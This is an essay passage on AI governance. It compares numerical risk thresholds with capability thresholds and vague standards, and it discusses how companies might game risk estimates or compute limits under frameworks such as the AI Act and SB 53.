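*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that governments and companies should start defining risk thresholds. These apply directly to the harm people care about, whereas capability thresholds can turn out too strict or too lax. Risk thresholds can use the same unit for different dangers, so a company doesn't spend heavily on a small risk and neglect a large one. Setting them in advance also stops a company from moving the limit to fit its estimate.

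Nuclear power and aviation both have numerical limits on risk. The UK's nuclear regulator treats a plant's risk of killing a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those levels, operators must follow a principle common in such industries and keep reducing the risk until the cost of further measures would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

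Koessler and colleagues don't think AI risk estimates are reliable enough to use this way. They recommend using a risk threshold mainly to help choose a capability threshold. Suppose a government will tolerate a rise of 0.1 percentage points in the annual chance of a successful attack on a city's water supply. A risk model estimates that AI able to solve a certain hacking task would raise the chance by 0.05 points, and that AI able to solve a harder task would raise it by 0.3. The developer sets the capability threshold at the harder task and adds safeguards if its AI can solve it. The test result is fairly certain, but the choice of task depends on the risk model's estimates. If the true effect of the easier task is three times the estimate, or 0.15 points, AI that can solve only that task would exceed the government's limit without triggering the safeguards.

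Khlaaf and Myers West argue that these decisions belong to the public, and that AI companies and safety organisations have taken them over and used a supposed arms race with China to justify accepting more risk. In Starr's view, technical experts in a democracy estimate how large a risk is, and elected representatives and regulators decide whether to accept it. Khlaaf and Myers West say that companies now do both, making claims about avoiding "catastrophe" without defining the word. They contrast this with the formal safety levels that engineers use for critical equipment, the strictest of which allows a safety function to fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed.

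Koessler and colleagues also call regulators the most legitimate people to define risk thresholds, so they disagree with Khlaaf and Myers West less than the tone suggests. The two groups differ over what companies should do until regulators set thresholds. Koessler and colleagues encourage companies to experiment, because companies already accept some level of risk with every release and others could at least criticize an explicit limit. Khlaaf and Myers West fear that the companies' own limits will become the accepted ones.

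The charge that industry has lowered the limits is strongest for military and critical systems, where strict limits existed before anyone proposed adding a language model. Exempting a model that can't meet those limits lowers the standard. General-purpose chatbots had no earlier limits to lower. However, Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions of their frameworks without a clear explanation, which supports a narrower form of the charge.

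### Gaming a number and gaming a word

Once a numerical limit is set, companies are tempted to adjust the risk estimate instead of the limit. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that companies could use the uncertainty in these estimates to get the answer they want. Suppose the limit is 1% and the honest estimate is 3% a year. If nobody has specified the period, the company can report the chance per quarter, about 0.8%. Koessler and colleagues suggest bringing in outside assessors and having separate people estimate each step of a scenario, so that nobody can easily manipulate the overall estimate. A regulator can also prevent companies from choosing a convenient period by defining the event and the period along with the limit.

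Developers can easily stay below some thresholds even when the underlying measurements are hard to falsify. The AI Act classifies general-purpose models as posing systemic risk if their developers used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train them. A developer can't easily hide a tenfold difference in computing, but it has a reason to stay just below the threshold, even if the resulting model is almost as dangerous as one above it.

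Under a vague standard, such as "reasonably likely" to cause significant harm, a company has no exact threshold to stay just below, and a court may disagree with its judgment. A vague standard can also cover dangers that nobody foresaw. *AI's Risky Business* (Budish, 2021) argues for qualitative assessment through public and political debate partly for this reason, since AI changes quickly and the same system can be harmless in one place and harmful in another.

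That advantage depends on someone other than the company interpreting the words. When companies assess themselves, vague wording is easier to game than a number. A company that judges for itself whether its model provides "meaningful uplift" doesn't need to manipulate an estimate, because almost any test result is compatible with the answer it prefers. If it manipulates a number, an auditor can at least check the assumptions and calculations, as readers of Enríquez's loss model can check its trimmed percentiles.

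SB 53 may encourage companies to make vague safety commitments. A company that promised to keep successful jailbreaks below 1% could face a fine if the rate reached 3%, while it would be much harder to show that a company had broken a promise of "appropriate" safeguards. Unless regulators require specific limits, a careful lawyer would advise the company to promise as little as possible.
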